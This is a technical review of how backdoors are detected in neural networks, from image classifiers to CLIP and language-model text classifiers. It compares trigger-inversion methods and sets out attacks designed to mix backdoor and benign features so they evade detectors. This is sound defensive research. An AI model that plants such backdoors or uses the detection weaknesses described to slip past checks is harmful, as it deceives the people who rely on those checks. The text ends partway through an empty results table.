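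A defender with a single model needs a probability or a threshold as well as a ranking. The report also gives the cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Lower is better, and a detector that always answered "50%" would score 0.69. Purdue's image-classification entries scored between 0.30 and 0.34. In one round, Indiana's detector ranked models better than chance, with an AUC of 0.71, but its cross-entropy was 6.19 because it was often confidently wrong.

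These results don't transfer directly to a defender who receives one model from a stranger, because some detectors were trained on many example models. SRI's TopoTrigger, for instance, recovers several candidate triggers and passes their shape, colour and effect on the labels to a classifier trained to recognise backdoored models. Its accuracy improved by about 10% with each tenfold increase in the number of example models. The competition scores also don't provide an independent test of FeatureRE or UNICORN, because the report lists results by team and repeats the original papers' figures for these two methods.

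Several TrojAI detectors succeeded without recovering the planted trigger accurately. ODSCAN searches for triggers in object detectors, which find and label several objects in one picture. The triggers it recovered often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, because many of these backdoors respond only to one exact pattern. Clean models also have adversarial patches that work more than half the time, so the success rate alone can't separate clean models from backdoored ones. ODSCAN also uses the model's confidence in each object's label, and it reached an AUC of 0.93 in one round. PICCOLO, a detector for text classifiers, isn't designed to reconstruct the exact trigger and still reached an AUC of about 0.9. The report's table of trigger-inversion results even includes a detector for game-playing agents that measures only how sensitive their decisions are to the input. Its AUC rounds to 1.00.

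False alarms came largely from natural features that work like triggers. Ex-Ray was developed to filter these out, and FeatureRE uses it under the name symmetric feature differencing. For two classes, it finds the smallest set of hidden units whose activations can be swapped to change the prediction in both directions. In a model that tells deer from horses, these might be units that respond to antlers. Ex-Ray then runs the same search on horses with and without the recovered trigger. If the two sets of units overlap substantially, the trigger probably just adds antlers, and Ex-Ray rejects it as natural. Ex-Ray reportedly improved the accuracy of ABS by 17% to 41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

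The method assumes that a planted trigger uses different units from those that normally separate the classes. Reese and colleagues describe related limits of trigger inversion in general, which works best when the trigger has a small, consistent effect in feature space and works poorly when several triggers lead to the same class or the trigger resembles ordinary data. They also warn that methods based on hidden representations may not generalise well across architectures, which fits FeatureRE's poor results on VGG16 in the BAN comparison. They add that defenders can't be certain a model is clean even after a repair.

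Speed also matters when there are many models to check. In one object-detection round, teams had ten minutes per model, but existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse would have needed about 50 hours on average.

### Can a person name the trigger?

A defender who can describe the trigger can warn users about it, search data for it and judge whether it is an attack or an ordinary feature. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether images generated from a backdoored model help people describe its triggers. Twelve backdoors were planted in a ResNet50 ImageNet classifier. Four triggers were patches, such as a smiley face or a strawberry. Four were styles applied to the whole picture, such as the look of wood grain. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which was meant to make the model classify the image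 as a cicada. The patches and styles caused the planted misclassification 82% to 100% of the time, but the ordinary objects did so only 31% to 43% of the time.

Casper and colleagues then ran seven existing methods that generate images without access to triggered data. One was TABOR, the successor to Neural Cleanse. TABOR was designed for small patches, so they widened its mask to the whole image for the style triggers. Another group uses hidden units. In one version, they doubled the activation of each unit in the second-to-last layer, picked the ten units that raised the target class most, and generated images that strongly activate those units. For every method, they produced 100 images per backdoor and showed people the ten with the lowest loss.

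On average, the most helpful method adjusts the internal values of an image generator until the resulting patch causes misclassification under many transformations. It helped more than TABOR or the images of single units. The generator's training keeps the patch fairly close to natural images, which probably makes it easier to recognise.

*The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) used the same twelve backdoors and invited researchers to improve on the earlier result, in which crowdworkers chose the right trigger from eight options 49% of the time. Guessing would give 12.5%. Entrants had to supply ten images or captions per backdoor, and one set a new record with a modified version of the image-generator method.

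Choosing from eight options is much easier than the defender's task, because a defender has no list that contains the answer. The methods in the benchmark were also given the target class. Identifying the trigger correctly in about half of the cases is therefore a modest result, especially since Casper and colleagues chose triggers that members of the public could easily recognise.

A recognisable image can still mislead. Casper and colleagues point out that a network may respond to something in a generated image other than the part a person recognises, so they also developed a method that pastes natural images into other pictures instead of generating new ones. *Isolate Trigger* shows a different failure in face recognition, where Neural Cleanse tended to draw parts of the target person's face instead of the planted trigger. An inspector could easily recognise such an image but would learn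 nothing about the trigger from it.

The benchmark doesn't include FeatureRE, UNICORN or BTI-DBF, and its multiple-choice test wouldn't suit many of the attacks these methods target. People struggle to see WaNet's warp or BppAttack's reduced colours even in images containing the real trigger, so a perfect reconstruction would look like an ordinary photograph. To recognise such a trigger, an inspector would need an enlarged picture of the difference between the clean and altered images, or a description of the transformation in words, such as "slightly bent" or "fewer colours".

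## What happens when backdoor and benign features cannot be separated?

FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF all assume separability, meaning that a network responds to a trigger through different units, or at least different directions in feature space, than it uses to recognise ordinary images. When this assumption is false, a search can miss a planted trigger or report an ordinary feature as a trigger.

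### The argument for separability

In the FeatureRE paper, Wang and colleagues argue that a successful attacker can't avoid making backdoor and benign features separable. If the last convolutional layer still mixed them, the content of some pictures would cancel the trigger, lowering the attack success rate, or imitate it, lowering benign accuracy.

This argument proves less than it seems to. With a linear head, let $w$ be the target class's weights minus the true class's weights, and $\beta$ the same difference between their biases. The model classifies the clean image $x$ correctly and sends its triggered version $T(x)$ to the target class only if

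$$w\cdot A(x)+\beta<0\qquad\text{and}\qquad w\cdot A(T(x))+\beta>0 .$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$w\cdot\big(A(T(x))-A(x)\big)\;>\;-\big(w\cdot A(x)+\beta\big).$$

To change the prediction to the target class, the trigger must raise that class's score by more than the true class's lead. This sets a minimum for the trigger's total effect but doesn't restrict which units produce it. They can be the same units the network uses to recognise real images of the target class.

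In the backdoored toy classifier, the trigger and real dogs activate the same unit, yet benign accuracy and attack success can both be perfect. The logits are $2a_1$ for cat and $a_2$ for dog. A white square drives unit 2 to 7, so the classifier labels every cat with $a_1$ below 3.5 as a dog. Clean images produce the same activations as before the backdoor was added, so benign accuracy doesn't fall. The trigger differs from real dogs only in how strongly it activates unit 2, which real dogs never drive above 4.

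FeatureRE and UNICORN could still find this trigger, because setting unit 2 to 7 also makes the network classify other pictures of cats as dogs. BTI-DBF could not, because its mask keeps unit 2 as a benign feature. The methods therefore need different kinds of separability. FeatureRE and UNICORN need the trigger's activations to have the same effect in other images, while BTI-DBF needs the trigger to use units that the network doesn't need to classify clean images.

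### Attacks designed to mix the features

Wang and colleagues tested their argument by training models in which the trigger's effect depended more on the rest of the picture. FeatureRE's detection accuracy was 65% on these models, down from 98% on ordinary BadNets models. A detector that labeled every model clean would score 50% on equal numbers of clean and backdoored models. If this test used 20 of each and FeatureRE raised one false alarm, as in the main experiments, it found only 7 of the 20 backdoored models.

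Under this attack, benign accuracy fell from 94.34% to 87.36% and the attack success rate fell from 99.98% to 93.67%. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that mixing the features damages the model. The result fits their argument, but it comes from only one attack, and a better one might do less damage. An attack that works 93.67% of the time is still dangerous, and a buyer with no comparable model might not find 87% accuracy suspicious.

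In the BAN paper, Xu, Liu and colleagues tested two published attacks by other researchers that were designed to hide the difference between benign and backdoor features. In one, SSDT, the trigger varies from image to image and works only on images from source classes the attacker chose. The other is Adap-Blend according to the paper's text but Adap-Patch according to its results table. The numbers below show how many of 20 ResNet18 classifiers for CIFAR-10 were detected as backdoored. BTI-DBF is the version with the penalty on mask size.

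| Attack | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adap-Patch | 18 | 15 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| SSDT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

In the table published by Xu, Liu and colleagues, the corrected BTI-DBF found every model, and every method found most of the Adap-Patch models. These results contradict their claim that BAN resists both attacks while other methods fail. FeatureRE even did better on the Adap-Patch models than on the ordinary patch, where it had found 14 of 20.

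One proposed explanation for the SSDT results is that the attack's backdoor features lie close to benign ones, so other methods struggle to distinguish them. But BTI-DBF also has to tell the two apart, and it detected all 20 models. The trigger's restriction to certain source classes may explain more. If a trigger works on only one of ten classes, it changes the prediction for about a tenth of all images. UNICORN looks for a change that works on more than 90% of images, so it would reject the true trigger even if the backdoor features were perfectly separate. BAN and BTI-DBF don't require every image to reach a fixed target class. The restriction doesn't fully explain FeatureRE's failure, because its published algorithm searches each pair of source and target classes separately.

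UNICORN's failure to flag any SSDT models is also strange because it flagged 6 of 20 clean ResNet18 models in the same paper. At that false-alarm rate, the chance of flagging none of 20 models is less than one in a thousand. The SSDT models may have been trained in a way that makes them resistant to any small universal change, or the settings may have differed. Either explanation would make the result weaker evidence about separability.

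### How BTI-DBF's repair held up

Xu, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that BTI-DBF relies to some extent on separability, and they tested its repair on several attacks that should make the features harder to separate. They designed one of these, "Adaptive BadNets", against their own method. In it, the features that BTI-DBF attributes to the backdoor are also meant to classify clean images correctly. In the composite attack, the trigger is a combination of ordinary features from different classes. The last row shows results for face recognition with an everyday object as the trigger. All figures are percentages.

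| Attack | Benign accuracy before | Attack success before | Benign accuracy after | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 92.82 | 99.88 | 92.00 | 1.36 |
| Adaptive BadNets | 92.52 | 99.98 | 91.05 | 0.78 |
| Adap-Blended | 94.68 | 81.46 | 92.28 | 1.85 |
| Composite | 92.79 | 97.10 | 90.63 | 1.88 |
| Everyday object (faces) | 82.53 | 99.96 | 73.92 | 2.86 |

The repair worked in every case, although it lowered the face model's accuracy by more than eight points. BTI-DBF's other defence, which cleans incoming images, kept the attack success rate at or below 5.32% in all five cases. However, these tests don't measure whether BTI-DBF can recognise a backdoored model, and retraining can remove a backdoor even with a poor copy of the trigger. Retraining on clean images alone would have been a useful control.

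Before repair, Adap-Blended succeeds less often than the ordinary Blend attack in the same paper (81.46% against 97.31%), as Wang and colleagues' argument predicts, but its benign accuracy is no lower. Adaptive BadNets is only 0.3 points less accurate than ordinary BadNets and succeeds no less often. If it really mixed the features, mixing them can leave accuracy and attack success almost unchanged. But Xu, Huang and colleagues suspect that obscuring the features is very difficult, in which case the attack may not have mixed them as intended. They don't report how well the leftover features classified clean images, which would settle the question. The BAN measurements suggest that obscuring the features isn't difficult, since even in an ordinary BadNets model, the activations outside the corrected mask classified clean images almost as well as those inside it.

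### Moving away from the source class

*Isolate Trigger* (2025) proposes a defence, IsTr, for attacks whose trigger overlaps with the features of the person or object in the picture. IsTr works at the input and uses no hidden layer. Neural Cleanse tends to draw the target person's face. To avoid this, IsTr pushes each image away from its own class without choosing a target class, then records which class the model predicts. A backdoor should make images change class sooner and end up in the same class more often. In the experiments, the share of images that changed class was eventually more than 20 percentage points higher for backdoored classes than for benign ones.

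To recover a more precise trigger, IsTr trains a second model $f_s$ on the defender's clean images. It perturbs the image to get $x_i$ and compares how strongly the two models react:

$$E_i=\|f(x)-f(x_i)\|_2-\|f_s(x)-f_s(x_i)\|_2 .$$

If both models respond equally to an eye or a nose, their responses cancel. IsTr restricts the trigger to places where $E_i$ is in a middle range, on the theory that a network responds most strongly to features of the source class, less strongly to a trigger, and least to noise.

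This replaces one separability assumption, that the trigger occupies its own hidden units, with another, that it shows up as a difference between the suspect model and a clean one. A model trained on a few clean faces will differ from a fully trained one in many ways unrelated to a backdoor, and the formula doesn't separate these differences from those caused by a trigger.

The reported results for IsTr are nonetheless good, though they count backdoored classes instead of models. In a face-recognition network with a smile as the trigger, IsTr identified 99% of the backdoored classes and Neural Cleanse 72%. When the trigger was a coloured square placed over the face, the figures were 99% and 95%, so Neural Cleanse still worked against an attack that supposedly evades it. The largest gaps came from stripes covering the whole image. IsTr found 99% of the backdoored classes on handwritten digits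 and 83% on traffic signs, while Neural Cleanse found 11% and 10%. On traffic signs, IsTr recovered the striped trigger much less accurately than the patch. The average pixel difference from the planted trigger was 0.29 for the stripes and 0.02 for the patch. The paper compares IsTr with Neural Cleanse and two other input-space methods, but not with FeatureRE, UNICORN or BTI-DBF.

### Triggers in models that nobody attacked

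IsTr also found triggers in clean models. These false triggers pushed 81.42% of handwritten digits, 73.66% of traffic signs and 90.48% of faces into one class. In the traffic-sign model backdoored with stripes, the recovered trigger caused 82% of images to be misclassified, a lower rate than in the clean face model. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but a defender can't take a high success rate as proof of an attack.

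Some of these triggers are universal adversarial patterns, which may look like noise. Others show recognisable features of the target class. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) report in *EX-RAY* that a 25×25-pixel patch with the eyes and beak of a junco, a small songbird, makes a clean ImageNet classifier they downloaded label 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos. They call this a natural trigger and consider such triggers inevitable, because any two classes differ in some features and pasting in enough of those features will change the prediction.

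Natural triggers can be as small as planted ones. In the second round of the TrojAI competition, one clean model had to distinguish two blue octagonal signs that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. ABS and Neural Cleanse both reported the model as backdoored, and the trigger ABS recovered resembled the symbol.

Allowing larger triggers makes the problem worse. The planted polygons in that round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a scanner limited to small triggers would miss some of them. When Liu, Shen and colleagues let ABS search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

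Geometry doesn't distinguish the two kinds either. Wang, Ding and colleagues, in *Training with More Confidence* (2022), prove a theorem about a trigger that works on every possible input in a model with no other triggers. The triggered inputs then form a single region

$$\{x : \mathrm{diag}(m)\,x=\mathrm{diag}(m)\,t\},$$

which contains every image that has the pattern's values at the masked pixels. They call it a hyperplane, using the term as loosely as the FeatureRE paper does. The theorem follows almost directly from what it means to paste in a fixed pattern. It applies whether an attacker put the association there or the network learned it from ordinary data.

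They also developed a training method that resets units whose response is nearly linear, because they think such units carry the trigger. On average, it cut the success rate of poisoning attacks by a factor of 54.83, but that of natural triggers by a factor of only 1.75. This fits the view in *EX-RAY* that natural triggers are harder to remove because they reflect real similarities between classes. *Isolate Trigger* reports a far better repair, which cut its trigger's success rate in the clean face model from 90.48% to 0.17%. But retraining on one recovered trigger will make that trigger fail, and a new search might still find another.

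Researchers disagree about whether a scanner should report natural triggers. Liu, Shen and colleagues compare them to false alarms from a virus scanner, and point out that the model's creator has done nothing wrong. Wang, Ding and colleagues reply in effect that an attacker can recover a natural trigger and use it like any other. Which side is right depends on the decision being made. A trigger's origin matters when deciding whether to trust a supplier, but not when deciding whether a model is safe to use in a car, since either kind of trigger could make it misread a no-entry sign.

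### Symmetric feature differencing

Ex-Ray's symmetric feature differencing tests whether a recovered trigger acts through the same hidden units that normally distinguish the victim class $V$ from the target class $T$. Its first mask $m$ is the smallest that satisfies two conditions for clean images $x_V$ and $x_T$:

$$B\big((1-m)\odot A(x_V)+m\odot A(x_T)\big)\ \text{predicts } T,$$
$$B\big((1-m)\odot A(x_T)+m\odot A(x_V)\big)\ \text{predicts } V.$$

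Ex-Ray finds the second mask by running the same search with triggered images of $V$ in place of $x_T$. If the two masks largely overlap, it considers the trigger natural and rejects it.

Suppose the toy classifier has a third unit that responds only to a white square, so that the dog logit is $a_2+a_3$. A cat produces activations (3, 1, 0) and a dog produces (1, 4, 0). Swapping unit 1 or unit 2 alone changes the prediction from dog to cat, but changing it from cat to dog requires swapping both, so the first mask is {1, 2}. Adding a white square to the cat changes its activations to (3, 1, 7), and the dog logit exceeds the cat logit by 8 to 6. Swapping unit 3 alone changes the prediction in either direction, so the second mask is {3}. The masks don't overlap, so the method correctly treats the trigger as planted.

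If the square instead raises the dog unit to 7, the cat's activations become (3, 7, 0) and the second mask is {2}. Because {2} is a subset of {1, 2}, the method would misclassify a planted trigger as natural. Symmetric feature differencing therefore also depends on separability, but only for one pair of classes. The trigger may consist of ordinary features as long as they aren't the ones that distinguish $V$ from $T$. In a face-recognition model, for example, a third person's features could serve as a trigger and the method would still classify it as planted.

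Because the method exchanges activations of the same unit between images, rescaling a unit doesn't change the result. Comparing activations directly works less well. In one backdoored TrojAI model, the distance between the average activations of triggered images and those of the target class was 0.59. In the clean model with the octagons, it was 0.74, although a natural trigger should be closer to its target class. Restricting the comparison to units that an attribution method had ranked as important gave distances of 0.22 and 0.21, which barely distinguish the models.

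On TrojAI models from rounds 2 to 4, symmetric feature differencing removed 78% to 100% of ABS's false alarms but raised the rate of missed backdoors by up to 30%. Liu, Shen and colleagues call this increase small, which understates the upper end of the range. The published version, *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), also covers attacks with large triggers, such as composite images, reflections and filters. It reports 80% to 88% accuracy, compared with 50% to 70% for three existing scanners.

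FeatureRE uses the same test to reject universal adversarial patterns. This should work when a pattern acts through the units that normally distinguish the two classes. A pattern that pushed inputs into the target class through other units would look like a planted backdoor, and the defender would get a false alarm.

### Can any method tell them apart?

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) argues that no method can separate backdoor features from benign ones in general, because without assumptions about how the training data arose, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

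Imagine a training set in which many pictures of dogs include a tennis ball, and a model that learns to predict "dog" whenever it sees one. The photographers may simply have liked that subject, or an attacker may have added the pictures to create a trigger. If both histories can produce the same training set $D$ with the same probabilities, they also lead to the same distribution of trained models $f$. For any detector $d$ that examines the data, the model or both,

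$$\Pr[d(D,f)=1\mid\text{planted}]=\Pr[d(D,f)=1\mid\text{natural}] .$$

When a backdoor can't be distinguished from a natural feature, a detector's detection rate on the backdoor equals its false alarm rate on the natural feature. More computing power or a better search wouldn't help, because the two differ in their origin, which the data doesn't record.

Real attacks may still be detectable despite this argument, since many leave evidence that a natural feature would not. For example, a picture of a cat with a white square and the label "dog" is mislabelled, but recognising the error requires knowledge from outside the data, in this case what a cat looks like. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that existing defences rely on such assumptions, often without stating them. In trigger inversion, the limits on mask size, image change and variation in the activations are all assumptions about how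 planted triggers differ from natural features.

One detection method assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature is strong if adding one more training example that contains it greatly improves the model's predictions on other examples that contain it. The method estimates this strength by training many models on random subsets of the data, then looks for the group of examples that most improve predictions on one another. It has theoretical guarantees if the assumption holds, but it would fail if the data contained a stronger natural feature, such as a watermark that appears only on pictures of one class.

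This method requires the training set, so a defender who has only the finished model can't use it. Clean samples from a trusted source can supply some of the missing information. If tennis balls often appear with dogs in those samples too, the association is probably natural. But ten pictures of dogs are too few to conclude much from the absence of a tennis ball.

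## What takes the place of pixels in encoders and language models?

The searches described so far change an image and check which class the model predicts. An encoder turns an image into a vector, called an embedding, so there is no predicted class to check. A defender can check a language model's output, but the input consists of words, which gradient descent can't adjust in small steps.

### Searching an encoder with a reference image

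BadEncoder, the standard attack on image encoders, trains the encoder to give triggered images nearly the same embeddings as a few reference images from the attacker's target class, while keeping the embeddings of clean images close to those a clean encoder produces. Classifiers built on the encoder then inherit the backdoor.

To search such an encoder, Wang and colleagues replace UNICORN's classification loss with a similarity between embeddings. For an encoder $E$ and one reference image $r$, the search maximises

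$$\sum_{x\in X}\mathrm{sim}\big(E(\tilde x),\,E(r)\big),$$

where $\tilde x$ is the altered image. A real image produces the target embedding, and the search changes only images, so the target and every embedding it considers are reachable.

They tested this on an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 with a white square as the trigger, and trained classifiers on top of it for another set of photographs. The recovered triggers succeeded 99.92% of the time for aeroplanes, 99.75% for lorries and 91.35% for horses, an average of 97.01%, compared with 97.87% for the planted trigger. The recovered patch appeared in the correct corner.

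This shows that the search can recover a simple trigger when the defender already knows the target. The experiment used reference images of the attacker's own target classes. A defender with a ten-class classifier can try all ten classes, but an encoder has no such list, and the attacker could have chosen any kind of image. The experiment also included no clean encoder. Small changes to an image can move its embedding far in a clean encoder too, so high similarity alone would not prove there is a backdoor.

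### Text as the target

CLIP, a widely used image-text model, has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce embeddings in the same space. It classifies a photograph by comparing the photograph's embedding with those of phrases that name the possible classes. The target of a backdoor is therefore a piece of text, which could be almost anything.

*InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) narrows this down with the 1,000 class names of ImageNet. It computes one small perturbation that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible, then takes the class whose share of the predictions rises most as the target. In a model backdoored with BadCLIP, an attack designed for CLIP, the share of "mushroom" rose by 97.23 percentage points. The signals were weaker for the other attacks. With WaNet, "mushroom" rose by 26.38 points and "agaric", a kind of mushroom, by 25.99. With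 BadEncoder, the largest rise was 4.20 points, though the next largest was 0.58. As with BTI-DBF, the rule yields a target class even for a clean model.

InverTune then searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern in pixel space, as Neural Cleanse does, by minimising

$$5\,L_{\text{align}}+0.5\,L_{\text{emb}}+L_{\text{sim}}+0.01\,\|m\|_1 .$$

$L_{\text{align}}$ is low when the altered image matches the target text better than it matches the other class names:

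$$L_{\text{align}}=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(E_I(\tilde x),E_T(y_t))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(E_I(\tilde x),E_T(y_j))/\tau\big)} .$$

$E_I$ and $E_T$ are the image and text encoders, $y_t$ is the target text, and $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity matter. At $\tau=0.01$, a text whose similarity is 0.05 higher than another's is about 150 times as likely. $L_{\text{emb}}$ is the distance between the embeddings of the altered and original images, after both embeddings are scaled to length 1. $L_{\text{sim}}$ is one minus the structural similarity (SSIM) of the two images, and the last term keeps the mask small.

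The first two terms conflict, because the image has to match "mushroom" without its embedding moving far. Sun and colleagues had observed that triggered images in the BadCLIP model form their own cluster, separate from real mushrooms. A search that only maximised the match might add a mushroom to the image, and $L_{\text{emb}}$ discourages that. The recovered BadCLIP trigger had a success rate of 89.72% when $L_{\text{emb}}$ had a weight of 0.5, but only 57.17% at a weight of 5 and 79.89% at 0.1.

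After every step, InverTune clamps the mask to values between 0 and 1 and the pattern to values between −1.7922 and 2.1461, the range of CLIP's preprocessed colours. Hidden activations have no natural limits of this kind. The pattern's limits are slightly too loose because CLIP preprocesses red, green and blue differently, while InverTune uses one range wide enough for all three. A blue value can therefore fall about 22 levels below zero on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

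To repair the model, InverTune finds the layers and units whose activations change most when it adds the recovered trigger. It retrains only those units to respond to triggered images as they do to clean ones. A second loss term preserves the match between clean images and text. The table shows the results on ImageNet, in per cent, for a CLIP model with a ResNet50 image encoder.

| Attack | ASR, planted trigger | ASR, recovered trigger | ASR, planted trigger after repair | BA before repair | BA after repair |
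|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 87.73 | 83.73 | 0.02 | 58.21 | 56.12 |
| Blend | 96.35 | 90.21 | 0.14 | 58.74 | 53.50 |
| SIG | 82.57 | 76.38 | 0.28 | 58.30 | 54.27 |
| WaNet | 96.18 | 90.81 | 0.09 | 58.64 | 54.76 |
| BadEncoder | 80.13 | 75.58 | 1.02 | 53.10 | 55.84 |
| BadCLIP | 98.36 | 89.72 | 0.49 | 58.32 | 55.25 |

The repair left a lower attack success rate than four competing defences in all but one case. Under the best competing defence, BadCLIP still succeeded 17.78% of the time. The repair reduced the success rate by an average of 89.88 points across the six attacks. The abstract gives the average as 97.87, but that is the figure for BadCLIP alone. On a larger transformer-based encoder, the repair lowered benign accuracy by about seven points.

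The recovered WaNet trigger succeeds 90.81% of the time even though it is a fixed pattern, perhaps because it imitates the artefacts of the warp, as Neural Cleanse's trigger did. It was evidently close enough to the real trigger for the repair to work. InverTune also needs far more data than FeatureRE or UNICORN. Its search used 50,000 ImageNet images, though that is a tenth of what its competitors used.

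### Most embedding vectors match no word

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table. BERT, a language model often used for text classification, has 30,522 tokens, each with a vector of 768 numbers. Everything after the lookup is differentiable, so a defender can run gradient descent over the vectors. However, text can produce only 30,522 points in that 768-dimensional space, one for each token.

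*PICCOLO*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, describes a text classifier from the TrojAI competition whose trigger word was "immensity". A search over embedding vectors found one that caused the classifier to assign all 20 test sentences to the target class. The nearest real word was "lankan", which had that effect on only 25% of the sentences.

One remedy is to search over weighted mixtures of real tokens. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, a method known as DBS, write each position in the trigger as

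$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,e(c_j),\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{\exp(w_j/\lambda)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k/\lambda)} ,$$

where $e(c_j)$ is the vector of token $c_j$. The shares $\alpha_j$ are positive and add up to 1, and the search adjusts the weights $w_j$. This prevents extreme vectors, and the limit needs no fixed scale, because multiplying the whole embedding table by ten also makes the allowed region ten times larger.

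A mixture of tokens can still succeed when no single token does. Suppose each token has two numbers $(e_1,e_2)$ and the target class leads by $1-|e_1-e_2|$, which a model can compute with two ReLU units. "Lorry" is (2, 0) and "plum" is (0, 2), so both fail with a lead of −1. Their equal mixture is (1, 1), which succeeds with a lead of +1. No text contains this mixture, so the model was never trained on it and need not handle it sensibly.

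Lowering the temperature $\lambda$ pushes the search towards a single token. Suppose the weights are 2 for "lorry" and 1 for "plum". At $\lambda=10$, the shares are about 52% and 48%, and the mixture succeeds with a lead of 0.90. At $\lambda=1$, they are 73% and 27%, and the lead falls to 0.08. At $\lambda=0.1$, the mixture is almost entirely "lorry", the lead is −1, and the false trigger no longer works. A token that works alone, such as one at (3, 3), would keep its lead as the mixture narrowed to it.

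DBS starts at a high temperature because at a low one the loss has many steep local minima at tokens that don't activate the backdoor. It lowers the temperature only once the loss is small. If the loss doesn't become small again at the lower temperature, DBS randomises the search or raises the temperature again. A planted trigger should have a very small loss, so a large loss indicates that the search is stuck.

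A low temperature doesn't guarantee a single token. If "lorry" and "plum" have exactly equal weights, the mixture stays half and half at every temperature, and its loss stays low. A small difference in the weights is enough to break the tie. At $\lambda=0.01$, a difference of 0.1 makes one token's share about 22,000 times the other's. A defender should still test the heaviest token by itself before accepting it as the trigger.

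Shen and colleagues tested DBS on 1,584 models from TrojAI and 120 with stealthier attacks. Its largest gains in detection accuracy over each of four earlier methods ranged from 12.2 to 43.4 points. Retraining on the recovered triggers reduced the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

PICCOLO also searches over mixtures, but it mixes whole words, since a rare word may consist of several tokens. Liu and colleagues treat the words with the largest shares of the mixture as suspects and test whether the model is unusually good at detecting any of them in a text. They argue that a backdoored model has to recognise at least some of its trigger's words, even when the search can't reconstruct the whole phrase.

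### A working word may be the wrong word

Restricting the search to real words makes the result readable, but the word may still not be the trigger. Xie, He and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion*, describe a TrojAI model in which the made-up-looking word "marven" pushes texts into the target class more strongly than the planted trigger, "tale". Their method, SemInv, assumes that an attacker wants the triggered text to read naturally. It uses a separate language model to measure how surprising a text is:

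$$\ell_{\text{sem}}(x)=-\sum_i \log p(x_i\mid x_1\cdots x_{i-1}).$$

The search minimises the classification loss plus 0.1 times a penalty. The penalty is $\ell_{\text{sem}}$ of the trigger itself plus the change in $\ell_{\text{sem}}$ that the trigger causes in the surrounding text. If the language model gives "tale" a probability of one in a thousand at some position and "marven" one in ten million, they contribute about 6.9 and 16.1 to $\ell_{\text{sem}}$. After multiplying by 0.1, the difference is 0.92, so the search selects "tale" unless "marven" has a much lower classification loss. This constraint relies on a guess that the attacker chose a trigger that reads as likely text, and it could penalise a planted trigger made of nonsense letters.

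SemInv then tests the recovered trigger at the start, middle and end of the text, on texts from different classes, and at shorter lengths. Many TrojAI backdoors work only in one position or on one class, so a large difference in success suggests that someone planted the trigger. Xie and colleagues chose these tests using 25 clean and 25 backdoored example models.

Xie and colleagues report modest gains in detection accuracy, 1.2% to 3.3% over PICCOLO and DBS on the test sets. They acknowledge that the recovered triggers still have limited accuracy. The hardest attack for all the methods was SOS, which trains the model to respond only when every word of the trigger is present.

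### Scoring tokens directly

A defender can avoid mixtures by trying real tokens one at a time. *CSO-LLM*, published in June 2026, does this for language models that classify texts by answering with one of a few fixed words. For a candidate trigger $z$ and target class $t$, it computes the score

$$M_t(z)=\text{average of } \big[p(\text{true class})-p(t)\big]$$

over clean texts from other classes with $z$ added. The lower the score, the better the trigger works.

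This score alone favours words that fit the target class. The researchers trained Flan-T5-small, a small language model, to recognise positive film reviews, and planted the trigger "Tell me seriously." The best single token for the positive class was "Effective", while "seriously" ranked 830th. Among three-token phrases, the true trigger ranked 1,892nd. In a clean model, the best tokens included "loves" and "masterpiece", which are natural triggers like the antlers and beaks in image models.

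A list of forbidden words would not solve this, because the model gave "seriously" by itself at least a 98% chance of being positive. The method instead compares what happens inside the model. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations at one hidden layer for text $x$, taken at the last token. The penalty is

$$C_t(z)=\text{average of }\cos\big(\phi(x{+}z)-\phi(x),\ \phi(x')-\phi(x)\big),$$

where $x$ is a clean text from another class and $x'$ is a clean text from the target class. It is high when the candidate moves a text in the same direction as a real change of class would.

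In the toy classifier, a cat at (3, 1) and a dog at (1, 4) differ by (−2, 3). A trigger that works through a separate third unit changes the cat's activations at a right angle to this difference, so its penalty is 0. A trigger that raises the dog unit from 1 to 7 has a penalty of 0.83, although it is also a planted backdoor. The method therefore also assumes a form of separability between directions in the hidden layer.

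The search minimises $M_t+\lambda C_t$. With $\lambda=50$, "seriously" rose from 830th place to second, and "Effective" fell from first to 2,354th. At this weight, a difference of more than 0.04 in the penalty outweighs the full range of $M_t$, from −1 to 1. The direction of the change evidently identified the trigger far better than the success rate did.

To find longer triggers, the method keeps the 20 best tokens, tries adding each of the other tokens to them in every order, and again keeps the best 20. It stops when the score improves by less than 5%. A detection-only version runs gradient descent over embedding vectors and never converts them back to tokens.

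The defender can choose $\lambda$ and the hidden layer without outside example models. The defender makes copies of the suspect model, plants a known trigger ("nb cf") in ten of them, retrains another ten on clean texts, and picks the settings that best tell the two groups apart. The experiments used $\lambda=30$. Calibrating the search on the suspect model is a practical way around the difficulty that FeatureRE and UNICORN had with models from other laboratories.

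The researchers tested Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on questions from seven topics. They planted either "Tell me seriously" or the rare token "mb" as the trigger, with and without changing the labels of the poisoned texts, and trained ten models for each of the four combinations. A detection counts only if the method also identifies the right target class. "Score only" is the token search without the penalty.

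| Method | Backdoored models detected (of 40) | Clean models flagged (of 10) | Tokens of "Tell me seriously" recovered (of 60) | "mb" recovered (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
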